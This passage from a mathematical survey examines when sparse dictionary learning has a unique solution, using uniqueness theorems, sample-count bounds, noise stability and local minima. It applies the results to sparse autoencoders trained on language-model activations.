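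Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, object instead that the last condition comes close to assuming uniqueness. They restate it as a requirement that no $k$-dimensional subspace contain $k+1$ samples unless $k$ true atoms span it. Their objection seems a bit harsh. The restated condition is easier to defend than the conditions on the rival, because it concerns only the data and random coefficients satisfy it with probability one.

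### Hillar and Sommer's theorem

Hillar and Sommer removed every condition on the rival except that it have $m$ columns and use $k$-sparse codes. They showed that there is a fixed list of $k\binom mk^2$ codes such that, for any dictionary $A$ with spark greater than $2k$, the samples that $A$ produces from these codes have an essentially unique sparse coding.

The case $k=1$ needs only $m$ samples, one for each atom. Let sample $i$ be the atom $a_i$ itself. A rival with 1-sparse codes must rebuild it from a single atom of its own, so

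$$a_i=c_i\,b_{\pi(i)},$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the index of the rival atom and $c_i$ is its coefficient. For $k=1$ the spark condition means that no atom is zero and no two atoms are parallel. It follows that $c_i\neq0$. It also follows that the rival uses a different atom for each sample, because if $\pi(i)=\pi(j)$ then $a_i$ and $a_j$ are multiples of the same vector, and so parallel. The rival therefore uses $m$ different atoms. Since it has only $m$, they are all multiples of true atoms, and $B$ is $A$ up to order and scale.

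The last step depends on the cap on the rival dictionary's size. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) point out in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that, without a cap, a trivial dictionary could contain a separate atom for each sample.

For larger $k$, the first step is to match subspaces. We take $k\binom mk$ samples on each support $S$, with coefficients such that any $k$ of the samples are linearly independent. Hillar and Sommer use powers of distinct numbers as the coefficients. For $k=2$, these could be $(1,1)$, $(2,4)$, $(3,9)$ and so on, no two of which are parallel.

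A rival has to code each of these samples on one of its own supports, and it has only $\binom mk$ of them. (If a rival code has fewer than $k$ nonzero entries, add any other atoms to make up the number.) By the pigeonhole principle, at least $k$ of the $k\binom mk$ samples land on the same rival support $S'$. These $k$ samples are independent, so they span the whole subspace that the atoms in $S$ span. They also lie in the span of the rival atoms in $S'$, which has at most $k$ dimensions. So the two subspaces are equal:

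$$\mathrm{span}(A_S)=\mathrm{span}(B_{S'}).$$

This holds for every $S$. Each true subspace is therefore also a rival subspace.

### From subspaces to atoms

Many pairs of vectors span the same plane, so matching subspaces doesn't guarantee matching atoms. Hillar and Sommer's main lemma uses two consequences of the spark condition to get from matching subspaces to matching atoms.

Different true supports span different subspaces. If two spanned the same subspace, a sample that uses all the atoms of the first support would also have a code on the second, which the spark condition rules out. Each true support therefore matches a different rival support. There are as many rival supports as true ones, so every set of $k$ rival atoms spans one of the true subspaces.

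Second, two true subspaces meet only in the span of the atoms they share. A vector that lies in both has a code on each support. Because sparse codes are unique, the two codes are the same, so their nonzero entries lie in both supports.

Now let $k=2$. The rival atom $b_1$ spans one true plane with $b_2$ and a different true plane with $b_3$. Since both planes contain $b_1$, they meet in more than the zero vector, so they share a true atom. They can't share two, or they would be the same plane. The planes therefore meet in the line through that one atom, and $b_1$ must be a multiple of it.

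The same argument applies to every rival atom. Two rival atoms can't be multiples of the same true atom, because together they span a plane. The $m$ rival atoms are therefore the $m$ true atoms, up to order and scale.

For larger $k$, the intersection step turns matched $k$-dimensional subspaces into matched $(k-1)$-dimensional ones. Repeating it eventually leaves lines, where the $k=1$ argument applies.

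Hillar and Sommer illustrate the bookkeeping with three atoms in three dimensions. Suppose the planes match as follows:

| True pair | Rival pair |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 1, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 2, 3 | 1, 3 |

True atom 1 belongs to the first two true pairs, and the matching rival pairs share only rival atom 2, so $a_1$ is a multiple of $b_2$. Similarly, $a_2$ is a multiple of $b_3$ and $a_3$ is a multiple of $b_1$.

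Once the dictionaries match, the codes match too. After reordering and rescaling, the rival code is a $k$-sparse code for the same sample in the true dictionary, and each sample has only one such code.

This proof holds whether the rival dictionary came from gradient descent, a lucky guess or any other method. Any dictionary of $m$ atoms that reconstructs all the samples exactly, with at most $k$ atoms active at a time, must be the true one. If a TopK autoencoder with the right number of latents reached zero loss on such a dataset, its decoder would therefore be correct. The theorem gives no reason to expect training to reach zero loss, and it doesn't cover a loss that is small but nonzero.

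### Unique codes without a unique dictionary

The spark condition makes the codes unique and makes the subspaces intersect where the argument needs them to. Unique codes alone don't guarantee a unique dictionary. Rotating the three atoms at 120° from the earlier example gives a different dictionary that codes the same data just as well. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' terms, code-level identifiability doesn't imply dictionary identifiability.

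The alternatives include more than rotations. Three vectors positively span the plane if every vector in the plane is a nonnegative combination of them, which happens whenever the angle between each pair of neighbours is less than 180°. The earlier argument for the 120° atoms works for any three such vectors, so every point in the plane has exactly one nonnegative code with at most two active atoms.

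For example, compare the atoms at 120° with

$$b_1=(1,0),\quad b_2=(0,1),\quad b_3=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(-1,-1).$$

The activation $\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2\right)$ has the code $(1,1,0)$ in the first dictionary and $\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2,0\right)$ in the second. Both codes are exact, nonnegative and 2-sparse. A researcher who requires only these properties could collect infinitely many samples without learning which dictionary produced them.

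Hillar and Sommer's proof fails here because any two atoms span the whole plane. The subspaces match because they are all the same, so intersecting them gives the plane instead of a line. Their theorem doesn't apply, since the three atoms have spark 3 and the theorem requires a spark above 4 when $k=2$. Requiring nonnegative coefficients makes the codes unique for a given dictionary, but the data still don't determine the dictionary.

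The same thing can happen in a much larger space. Suppose the directions of three features in a language model positively span a plane, and all the other features are perpendicular to it. Suppose also that every text activates either none of the three or exactly two. Then any other positively spanning trio in the plane reconstructs the data just as well, with the same number of active atoms. Texts that activate only one of the three would remove this ambiguity.

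Conversely, agreeing on a dictionary doesn't guarantee agreeing on the codes, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) show in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. In the simplest version of their construction, the dictionary contains two perpendicular atoms, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and two more in the same plane, along $e_1+\kappa e_2$ and $\kappa e_1+e_2$, with $0<\kappa<1$. Every activation in the plane has one exact code using the first pair and another using the second. Two autoencoders could therefore have the same decoder and the same reconstructions but activate different features.

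This construction is a good warning about comparing autoencoders by their decoders alone. But all its atoms lie in a single $k$-dimensional subspace, so the data couldn't have determined the dictionary. If two autoencoders did agree on it, something in their training would have to be the cause.

Garfinkle and Hillar give an example in which the data determine the dictionary, which has five perpendicular atoms $e_1,\dots,e_5$ and a sixth equal to $e_1+e_3+e_5$. The six atoms form a circle in this order, and only neighbouring pairs are ever active together. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem guarantees that 16 samples per pair, with no two of the 16 parallel, determine the whole dictionary. The activation $e_1+e_3$ nevertheless has two 2-sparse codes, because it also equals the sixth atom minus the fifth. So the spark condition isn't necessary for recovering a dictionary, but it is necessary for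 every $k$-sparse code to be unique.

### Random codes need fewer samples

The count of $k\binom mk^2$ is large because the codes must identify every suitable dictionary and rule out every possible alternative. If the coefficients are random, accidental alignments have probability zero, and Hillar and Sommer need only $k+1$ samples on each support.

For a fixed dictionary with spark greater than $2k$ and nonzero coefficients drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, with probability one, $k+1$ samples are linearly dependent only if they all have the same support. This is because the samples are dependent exactly when a certain polynomial in the coefficients equals zero. If the supports differ, some choice of coefficients makes the polynomial nonzero, so its zeros have zero volume.

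A rival support spans at most $k$ dimensions, so any $k+1$ samples that the rival dictionary codes on it are dependent. They must therefore all come from one true support. Each true support has only $k+1$ samples, so at most $k+1$ samples can be coded on any rival support. But there are $(k+1)\binom mk$ samples and only $\binom mk$ rival supports, so exactly $k+1$ samples are coded on each rival support, all from one true support. Each rival support therefore spans the same subspace as a true support, and the result then follows from the main lemma.

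This is the same count that Aharon and colleagues had, now without any conditions on the rival.

The random codes need fewer samples, but their guarantee is weaker. They work with probability one for a dictionary chosen beforehand, while the fixed codes work for every dictionary at once. Hillar and Sommer illustrate the difference with a fixed number $A$ between 0 and 1. A random number from the same interval almost surely differs from $A$, but no number in the interval differs from every possible $A$. They also prove an intermediate result, in which one random draw of codes works for almost every dictionary. The guarantee for a dictionary chosen beforehand seems the relevant one for interpretability, since the network's weights are already fixed when a researcher collects activations.

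With six atoms and two active at a time ($m=6$, $k=2$), there are 15 pairs of atoms. The fixed codes need 30 samples per pair, or 450 in total, while the random codes need three per pair, or 45. The spark has to exceed 4, so the activations need at least four dimensions.

Both counts assume that every support has enough samples. If the supports are random too, some will come up more often than others. For this case Hillar and Sommer give a count of $\frac{k+1}{\beta}\binom mk$, where $\beta$ is the allowed probability of failure. At $\beta=1\%$ this gives 4,500 samples for the small example, but a direct calculation shows that about 170 are enough to put three on every pair with 99% probability. Their count is much higher because the derivation treats every way of dividing the samples among the supports as equally likely, whereas independent draws make roughly even divisions much more likely.

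### The counts for a sparse autoencoder

The previous section's example had 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. Nelson and colleagues used these sizes for their autoencoders on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and trained each autoencoder on 512 million activations.

The number of possible supports is

$$\binom{4096}{40}\approx3\times10^{96}.$$

The table compares the sufficient counts for the small example and for an autoencoder of this size.

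| Codes | Guarantee | Sufficient samples | $m=6$, $k=2$ | $m=4096$, $k=40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Every dictionary with spark above $2k$ | $k\binom mk^2$ | 450 | $4\times10^{194}$ |
| Random coefficients, every support covered | A given dictionary with spark above $2k$, with probability one | $(k+1)\binom mk$ | 45 | $1.3\times10^{98}$ |

The 512 million training samples fall short of the smaller count by a factor of more than $10^{89}$. Even if each activation had a different support, the training data would include fewer than one in $10^{87}$ of the possible supports, and that fraction would remain negligible with any feasible amount of extra text.

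The required number of samples grows so quickly with $k$ that even much sparser codes would need too many. With 4,096 atoms and random coefficients, the theorem requires about 25 million samples at $k=2$. The study had many times that number, but at $k=3$ the requirement rises to 46 billion.

All these sample sizes are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary, so they don't rule out recovering the dictionary from 512 million activations. Hillar and Sommer describe how far their bounds can be lowered as an open problem, and they note that dictionary learning succeeds with less data in computer experiments.

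The proofs use more samples than necessary for at least two reasons. The first is that they use every support, although a few subspaces are enough to determine an atom. Garfinkle and Hillar showed that $m$ well-chosen supports are enough, so $m(k-1)\binom mk+m$ samples suffice for fixed codes. This lowers the count from 450 to 96 in the small example. The count for the autoencoder is still about $5\times10^{101}$ because of the second reason, which is that the pigeonhole step allows for a rival dictionary that scatters the samples from one true support across all of its own supports. Such a rival would be very peculiar if it still reconstructed every sample exactly, but the proof has to exclude it.

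An experiment by Nelson and colleagues gives direct evidence that far less data can be enough. They generated noiseless synthetic data from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, and trained several types of autoencoder on about 82 million samples each. The best type, which allowed negative coefficients and refined its code over several steps, reconstructed the data almost perfectly. Its dictionaries from separate runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 after matching (1 would mean identical directions). This measures agreement between runs, not with the true atoms, but it's hard to see why separate runs would converge on the same wrong dictionary and also get almost no reconstruction error. However, the synthetic data were about as favourable as data can be, because the atoms were random and the codes were random and independent, which isn't true of language model activations.

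Hillar and Sommer describe an older experiment on real data, in which the experimenters compressed 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural photographs to half their size with a random matrix and fitted a sparse dictionary to the result. The learned atoms looked like noise. But when the experimenters correlated the codes with the original, uncompressed patches, they recovered the same stripe-like Gabor functions that sparse coding finds in full images. They had drawn the patches at random from a database and had not tried to cover every support.

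Hillar and Sommer conclude that visible structure in the atoms shouldn't be the only test of success, since a dictionary can look meaningless even when its codes are right. For language models, this suggests looking at when a latent is active as well as at its decoder direction, which few people could interpret by eye.

### A much smaller bound for complete dictionaries

Cohen and Gillis removed the binomial coefficients for a complete dictionary, which has the same number $r$ of atoms and dimensions. The atoms are linearly independent, so the codes are unique once the dictionary is known.

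In this setting, the useful subspaces are hyperplanes, which have one dimension fewer than the whole space. If atom $j$ is inactive in a sample, the sample lies on the hyperplane that the other $r-1$ atoms span. There are only $r$ of these hyperplanes, compared with $\binom rk$ subspaces in the earlier proofs. Finding them all is enough, because each atom lies on the line where the $r-1$ hyperplanes that contain it meet. A sample with at most $k$ active atoms lies on at least $r-k$ of these hyperplanes.

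Cohen and Gillis ask how many samples on a true hyperplane $F$ guarantee that every rival dictionary also has $F$ as one of its hyperplanes. Suppose that any $r-1$ of these samples are linearly independent, and that some rival doesn't have $F$. Each of the rival's $r$ hyperplanes meets $F$ in only $r-2$ dimensions, so it contains at most $r-2$ of the samples. There are therefore at most $r(r-2)$ pairs of a sample and a rival hyperplane containing it. Each sample belongs to at least $r-k$ of these pairs, because its rival code has at least $r-k$ zeros and each zero puts it on a different hyperplane. So there can be at most $r(r-2)/(r-k)$ samples on $F$, and if there are more, every rival must have $F$ as one of its hyperplanes.

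So the dictionary is essentially unique if every true hyperplane contains

$$\left\lfloor\frac{r(r-2)}{r-k}\right\rfloor+1$$

samples in this kind of general position, where the brackets mean rounding down. Since each sample can count towards $r-k$ hyperplanes, the total is of order

$$\frac{r^3}{(r-k)^2}.$$

If a fixed fraction of the coefficients is zero, this number of samples grows only in proportion to $r$. For 768 atoms with a tenth of the coefficients zero, it is about 77,000. The earlier bounds depend on the number of possible supports, which in this case is above $10^{107}$.

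Cohen and Gillis also found a lower bound for $k=r-1$, where each sample may have just one inactive atom. When $r=3$, the samples can be rescaled to lie on a plane. The atoms are then the corners of a triangle, and the samples lie on the three lines through its sides. A second triangle explains the same data if its side lines also pass through all the samples. Two triangles can be drawn so that each side line of one crosses all three side lines of the other. If there is one sample at each of the nine crossings, both triangles explain all the data, even though each side line contains three samples.

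This contradicts a 2005 theorem by Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki that $r$ samples per hyperplane are enough. In general, the construction starts from two random dictionaries and puts $r-2$ samples on each intersection of their hyperplanes, which gives $r^3-2r^2$ samples that fit both dictionaries. The sufficient count for $k=r-1$ is $r^3-2r^2+r$, only $r$ more. For four atoms, 32 samples can still be ambiguous, while 36 suffice if they are suitably spread.

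The position of the samples matters as much as their number. When $r=3$, nine samples can also determine the triangle if four lie on one side line, three on another and two on the last, with no sample on more than one side line. Any three lines that cover all nine samples must include the first side line, because three other lines would cross it in at most three points and it holds four samples. The remaining two lines must include the second side line, because two other lines would cross it in at most two points and it holds three. The last two samples then fix the third line. The nine crossings in the ambiguous example require an exact alignment, which has probability zero if samples fall at random on the side lines.

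Fewer samples are needed if the codes are nonnegative, at least in this small case. The samples then have to lie on the sides of the triangle, instead of anywhere on the extended lines. Any three points of a triangle's boundary that lie on one line must be on the same side, so three samples on a side are enough to identify it, instead of four. Cohen and Gillis leave the question open for higher dimensions.

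This theorem is of little help with sparse autoencoders, partly because its general-position condition can be impossible to meet when codes are very sparse. For $r=768$ and $k=40$, the theorem requires 809 samples on each hyperplane, any 767 of them linearly independent. Each hyperplane is spanned by 767 atoms. The samples that don't use a given one of these atoms lie in a 766-dimensional subspace, so there can be at most 766 of them, and at least 43 samples must use that atom. Across all 767 atoms, that requires at least 32,981 uses, but 809 samples with at most 40 active atoms each provide no more than 32,360. No dataset satisfies the condition, so the theorem gives no guarantee for codes this sparse.

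Superposition is the more basic obstacle. In a complete dictionary, switching off one feature confines the sample to a hyperplane. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the other 4,095 normally still span the whole space, so the absence of one feature alone doesn't restrict where the sample can lie.

One could instead use the hyperplanes spanned by sets of 767 atoms, but there are about $10^{856}$ such sets, and Cohen and Gillis expect that identifying each hyperplane would take drastically more samples. Most of the hyperplanes would be unnecessary. For example, with four atoms in three dimensions and two active at a time, there are six planes, and any four of them are enough as long as each atom lies on two of those four. Cohen and Gillis leave it to future work to turn this observation into a sample count for overcomplete dictionaries.

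## Noise, a wrong dictionary size and local minima

The uniqueness theorems discussed so far assume exact data and a known number of atoms, but a researcher studying a language model has neither. The theorems also compare the true dictionary only with other dictionaries that fit the data, and do not show whether an optimiser would find one that fits.

### Recovery from noisy data

Garfinkle and Hillar extended the noiseless theorem to samples of the form $y_i=Ax_i+e_i$, where the noise $e_i$ has length at most $\eta$. A rival dictionary $B$ now only has to reconstruct each sample to within $\eta$, using a $k$-sparse code $z_i$. Since $Ax_i$ and $Bz_i$ are both within $\eta$ of $y_i$, they are within $\varepsilon=2\eta$ of each other. If $B$ has $m$ atoms and $\varepsilon$ is below a certain threshold, then some reordering and rescaling of its atoms satisfies

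$$\|a_j-b_j\|_2\le C\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }j.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the dictionary, the supports and the codes, but not on the noise, so halving the noise halves the bound.

The theorem can hold only for $\varepsilon$ below some threshold. Suppose $k=1$ and the data are one sample at each of two perpendicular unit atoms. Another dictionary can replace both atoms with their midpoint, which is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ away from each. If $\varepsilon$ is at least that large, this dictionary fits the data but contains neither original atom. The theorem's threshold for this example equals that distance.

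The theorem also requires sufficiently varied supports. Garfinkle and Hillar describe the supports as a hypergraph, a collection of sets whose points are the atoms. The collection has the singleton intersection property if, for each atom, the supports that contain it have only that atom in common. The noiseless proof found atoms by intersecting subspaces, and this property ensures that each intersection is a line. If two atoms always appeared together, the data would determine only the plane they span.

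Quite small collections of supports have the property. One way to build one is to arrange the $m$ atoms in a ring and use every run of $k$ neighbours, which takes only $m$ supports. When $m=k^2$, another way is to arrange the atoms in a square grid and use the rows and columns as supports, so each atom is the only one shared by its row and column. For 100 atoms with 10 active at a time, the grid uses 20 supports out of a possible 17 trillion.

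Each support in the collection needs $(k-1)\binom mk+1$ samples, any $k$ of them linearly independent. As in the noiseless proof, the pigeonhole principle then puts at least $k$ of them on the same rival support. With the ring design the total is

$$m(k-1)\binom mk+m,$$

the count that gave 96 for six atoms and two active features in the previous section.

Garfinkle (2020), in *A Tale of Two Dictionary Learning Problems*, compares the pigeonhole step to the birthday paradox, in which a surprisingly small group is likely to include a shared birthday. With six atoms in a ring, the rival dictionary has 15 possible pairs, so 16 samples per true pair guarantee that two of them share a rival pair. If samples fell on the rival pairs at random, 12 per true pair would produce this coincidence for all six true pairs with 99% probability. Garfinkle's own calculations for small collections also give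 near-certain success with a fraction of the full count. These results are only suggestive, because samples don't fall at random when the rival fits the data.

Many sparse autoencoders control the average number of active latents and let the number vary between inputs. Garfinkle and Hillar have a version of the theorem for this case, in which the rival minimises the total number of nonzero coefficients. Such a rival could use fewer than $k$ atoms on some samples and more on others. However, a rival support with fewer than $k$ atoms can hold at most $k-1$ samples from each true support, which limits how many samples can use fewer than $k$ atoms. Enough extra samples therefore restore the guarantee. The six-atom ring needs 528 samples instead of 96.

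### Dictionaries that fail the spark condition

The spark condition rules out ambiguities between all $k$-sparse codes, including codes that never occur. Garfinkle and Hillar assume a weaker condition, which requires only that the atoms in the union of any two supports in the collection be linearly independent.

Their example is the six-atom ring from the previous section, with atoms $e_1,\dots,e_5$ and $e_1+e_3+e_5$. Atoms 1, 3, 5 and 6 are linearly dependent, so the spark is 4, which is too low for the spark condition. But atom 3's neighbours, 2 and 4, are both outside the dependent set, so no two active pairs make up that set. Each atom also lies in exactly two pairs, which share only that atom, so the theorem applies.

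This is encouraging for language models, whose dictionaries may well contain some dependent atoms. Dependent combinations needn't prevent recovery if they never occur.

### How large the constant is

An error proportional to the noise can still be large, for example when subspaces meet at a small angle. If two planes in three dimensions meet at an angle $\theta$, tilting one of them by a small angle $\delta$ can turn their line of intersection by about $\delta/\sin\theta$. At $\theta=5°$, this multiplies the error by more than 11.

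A second source is that the proof requires many samples in each subspace, and crowded samples are nearly dependent. In the most favourable version of the ring, with six perpendicular unit atoms and samples of length one, each plane needs 16 samples. However we arrange them, two of the lines through them will be at most 11.25° apart. With this angle, Garfinkle and Hillar's formula gives $C\approx31$ at best. The noise then has to be below about 1.2% of the length of a sample for the theorem to apply.

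Garfinkle reports that a reviewer was concerned about the size of the constant. In simulations with random dictionaries that had a third more atoms than dimensions, the angle-dependent part of the constant became more concentrated as the dictionaries grew. Garfinkle conjectures that this holds generally, but the simulations didn't cover the effect of crowded samples. The bound also holds even when the noise always points in the most harmful direction, and random noise in high dimensions would probably do much less damage.

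### A learned dictionary of the wrong size

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so the number $\bar m$ of atoms in a learned dictionary will rarely equal the true number $m$. If $\bar m$ is less than $m$, Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem implies that no dictionary of that size can fit all the samples within the tolerance. If $\bar m$ is greater than $m$, the theorem guarantees that the learned dictionary recovers some of the true atoms.

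Suppose each true atom lies in exactly $r$ supports of the chosen collection. The collection doesn't have to include every support in the data, so a researcher can look for one with a small $r$. Each support also needs more samples than before, because the rival dictionary now has $\binom{\bar m}k$ possible supports instead of $\binom mk$.

The proof first matches each true support with a rival support of $k$ atoms that spans nearly the same subspace. It then counts how often rival atoms appear in these matched supports:

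1. The true atoms appear $mr$ times in the true supports. The matched supports have the same sizes, so the rival atoms also appear $mr$ times in total.
2. No rival atom appears more than $r$ times. If one did, more than $r$ true supports would have an atom in common, but each true atom lies in only $r$.
3. A rival atom that appears exactly $r$ times must be a true atom, up to noise and scale. The corresponding $r$ true supports share an atom, so they are all the supports that contain it, and by the singleton intersection property they have nothing else in common.
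4. Let $q$ be the number of rival atoms that appear $r$ times. The other $\bar m-q$ appear at most $r-1$ times each, so $mr\le qr+(\bar m-q)(r-1)$.

Rearranging the last inequality gives

$$q\ge m-(r-1)(\bar m-m).$$

The guarantee covers at least one atom as long as $\bar m(r-1)<mr$.

In the grid with $m=100$, each atom lies in one row and one column, so $r$ is 2. A learned dictionary of 110 atoms must contain at least 90 of the true ones.

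A dictionary with 110 atoms may contain only 90 of the 100 original atoms. For example, we can replace each of the ten atoms on the grid's diagonal with two new atoms, the diagonal atom minus its neighbour in the row and the diagonal atom minus its neighbour in the column. The first can replace the diagonal atom whenever its row is active, because adding the neighbour back gives the original. The second can do the same for the column. This dictionary reconstructs every sample exactly with at most ten active atoms, even if coefficients must be nonnegative. But it contains none of the ten diagonal atoms, only two context-dependent versions of each.

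The guarantee is much weaker when $r$ is large. For the ring with $m=4096$ and $k=40$, $r$ is 40, so each surplus atom reduces the guaranteed number of true atoms by 39. With 105 surplus atoms, the guarantee covers only one true atom. With one more, it covers none, even though the dictionary is less than 3% too large. For 4,096 atoms in a 64-by-64 grid, with 64 active at a time, $r$ would be 2 and the guarantee would hold until the learned dictionary had twice as many atoms as the true one.

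When the guarantee is empty, this counting argument can't rule out a competing dictionary with none of the true atoms. Recovery may still succeed, because an oversized dictionary might contain all the true atoms and leave the surplus unused. Whether it does depends on the objective and the optimiser.

### Local minima of the objective

A different line of work starts from an objective that people really minimise. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, studied the problem

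$$\min_{A,X}\sum_i\|x_i\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax_i=y_i\ \text{for every }i,$$

where the atoms have length one. The problem isn't convex, because the dictionary and the codes multiply each other. Gribonval and Schnass call the true dictionary locally identifiable if it is a local minimum, meaning that no nearby dictionary has a lower cost.

Two perpendicular atoms show how the $L_1$ norm can hold a dictionary in place. Turn $a_1$ by a small angle $t$ towards $a_2$. To keep reproducing a sample, its coefficient on $a_2$ must change from $x_2$ to about $x_2-tx_1$. If $x_2$ was zero, the cost rises by $|t||x_1|$. Otherwise, it changes by $-tx_1\,\mathrm{sign}(x_2)$, which may be a rise or a fall. No small turn of $a_1$ lowers the cost if

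$$\Big|\sum_{x_2\neq0}x_1\,\mathrm{sign}(x_2)\Big|<\sum_{x_2=0}|x_1|,$$

and the same condition with the atoms swapped covers $a_2$.

Samples with only feature 1 active therefore hold $a_1$ in place, while samples with both active pull it one way or the other. With random signs, the pulls mostly cancel. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability 0.7 in each of 1,000 samples, with a standard Gaussian coefficient when active. The right-hand side is then about 168, while the left-hand side is typically around 22. The true dictionary is therefore a local minimum, even though almost half the samples use both atoms and so aren't sparse.

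Gribonval and Schnass proved that, for complete dictionaries with coefficients of this kind, the true dictionary is a local minimum with high probability if its atoms don't overlap too much and the number of samples exceeds a constant times $m\log m$. This is far fewer samples than the combinatorial counts, and not every sample has to be sparse. *Local identifiability of l1-minimization dictionary learning* (2015) gives a condition for local identifiability that is sufficient and almost necessary.

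Geng, Wang and Wright extended local identifiability to overcomplete dictionaries in *On the Local Correctness of ℓ1-minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011). They assume random supports of exactly $k$ atoms and Gaussian coefficients with mean zero. The true dictionary is then a local minimum with high probability if $k$ is at most a constant over the mutual coherence $\mu$ and the number of samples is well above $m^3k$. This sparsity limit has the same form as the coherence condition for a known dictionary, so the coefficients don't need to be much sparser when the dictionary is unknown.

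For $m=4096$ and $k=40$, $m^3k$ is about 2.7 trillion, or about 5,000 times the 512 million activations Nelson and colleagues used for training. The combinatorial count is larger than their training set by a factor of $10^{89}$. The number of samples actually needed is probably much lower than $m^3k$. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, local minimisation recovered sufficiently sparse synthetic dictionaries from only $5m\log m$ samples, which would be about 170,000 for 4,096 atoms. Recovery changed fairly sharply from success to failure as the codes became less sparse.

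### Noise and nonnegative features

*Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2015) analyses noisy data with outliers. It uses the penalised loss from the first section instead of requiring exact reconstruction. For each sample, the loss is evaluated at the code that minimises it, rather than at an encoder's output. Under suitable conditions, this loss has a local minimum near the true dictionary.

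All these local results assume that positive and negative coefficients balance out. The latents of a sparse autoencoder are never negative, so the pulls in the example above no longer cancel. Suppose two perpendicular features are sometimes active together. The $L_1$ penalty shrinks both coefficients, so the reconstruction falls short along both atoms. Turning $a_1$ slightly towards $a_2$ makes up some of the shortfall along $a_2$. To first order, this lowers the total loss by

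$$\lambda t\sum_{\text{both active}}z_1,$$

where $z_1$ is the coefficient of feature 1. When feature 1 is active alone, turning its atom increases the loss only in proportion to $t^2$. A small enough turn therefore always lowers the total loss, and the true dictionary isn't a local minimum.

The error shrinks as $\lambda$ does, so it needn't be large. A TopK autoencoder has no $L_1$ penalty, so it avoids this source of error. Sparsity penalties have worse problems when co-occurrence is more extreme, as with hierarchical features, where one feature is active only when another is.

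### Beyond the spark limit

The results above require $k$ to be small compared with $1/\mu$. Schnass (2014), in *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries*, raised this limit to the order of $1/\mu^2$ with a different objective. The learned dictionary maximises the sum, over all samples, of the $k$ largest absolute inner products between the sample and the atoms.

The higher limit comes from random signs. Suppose a sample has $k$ active atoms of equal strength. In the worst case, the other atoms each contribute interference of $\mu$ times their strength, all in the same direction, so the total grows like $k\mu$. With random signs, the contributions partly cancel and the total grows like $\sqrt k\,\mu$. If $\sqrt k\,\mu$ is small, the active atoms can be distinguished from the inactive ones in most samples. Occasional mistakes in identifying the support have little effect on an average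 over many samples.

This allows approximate recovery beyond the spark limit. The objective still has a local maximum near the true dictionary even if some samples have sparser codes than the ones that generated them. The atoms can therefore be approximately recovered from the data as a whole when some individual codes are ambiguous.

The improvement is in how the limit grows with dimension, but the constants in the proof are unfavourable. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and 40 equally strong features, the theorem requires coherence below about 0.0035. The Welch bound puts the minimum at 0.033, so no dictionary of this size qualifies. Even at $k=1$, the required coherence is about 0.023, which is still below that minimum. Schnass's stricter theorem for exact recovery covers up to 15 equally strong features at this size if the dictionary reaches the Welch minimum.

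Choosing the wrong $k$ can also move the maximum. In Schnass's example, the atoms are perpendicular and every sample contains two features of equal strength, but the objective counts only the largest inner product. The true dictionary is then not a local maximum, because tilting one atom towards another improves the score on samples where both are active with the same sign, without lowering it on any others. Each sample with the tilted atom has another active atom that still gives the original score.

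### Local and global uniqueness

Local identifiability is weaker than the uniqueness discussed in the previous section because it excludes only rival dictionaries close to the true one, while the combinatorial theorems exclude every rival that fits the data. An optimiser therefore needs a good starting point to benefit from a local result.

The $2^m m!$ reorderings and sign changes of the true dictionary are all equally good solutions. These are harmless, but Geng and colleagues point out that nothing known in advance rules out exponentially many bad local minima as well.

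A bad local optimum is easy to construct for Schnass's objective with $k=1$. Take three perpendicular atoms that are equally common and equally strong. Suppose two learned atoms both point along $a_1$, and the third points halfway between $a_2$ and $a_3$. Moving the third atom towards $a_2$ loses more on $a_3$ than it gains on $a_2$. Moving one of the duplicates slightly towards $a_2$ doesn't help either, because the third atom still has a larger inner product with the samples generated from $a_2$.

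In Schnass's preliminary experiments, a simple algorithm for this objective started from random dictionaries and got stuck at solutions that shared most, but not all, of their atoms with the best solution. The main experiments started from the true dictionary, so they tested how accurate the nearby optimum was, not whether the algorithm could find it.

Some evidence suggests that the $L_1$ objective is better behaved. Gribonval and Schnass computed its value for every pair of directions in the plane, using 1,000 samples from two nearly perpendicular atoms. The only local minima were the true dictionary and its reordering. For complete dictionaries, *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) gives a global uniqueness result for sharp minima, where the cost rises at least in proportion to distance in every direction. Neither result covers the overcomplete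 dictionaries that superposition requires.

### How accuracy improves with data

Once an optimiser is near the right solution, the error in each atom typically falls as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of samples. Schnass proved this rate for the approach to the nearby optimum when $k$ is small enough for exact recovery. Ignoring logarithms and treating $k$ as fixed, an error of $\delta$ requires about $m^3n/\delta^2$ samples. Schnass describes Jenatton, Gribonval and Bach's requirement for the $L_1$ objective as roughly the same. Schnass's experiments, with dictionaries of 6 to 24 atoms, confirmed the $1/\sqrt N$ rate but suggested the factor $m^3$ is too pessimistic.

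A minimax lower bound is an error that no method can beat on every dictionary in a given class, however much computation it uses. Jung, Eldar and Görtz derived such bounds for dictionary learning.

The basic scaling is easy to see if we give the learner the correct codes for free. Estimating the atoms is then ordinary linear regression. With random supports, each atom is active in about $Nk/m$ samples, so the error in an atom is roughly

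$$\frac{\nu}{s}\sqrt{\frac{m}{Nk}},$$

where $\nu$ is the typical length of the noise and $s$ is the typical strength of a feature. A learner that has to work out the codes as well can't expect to do better.

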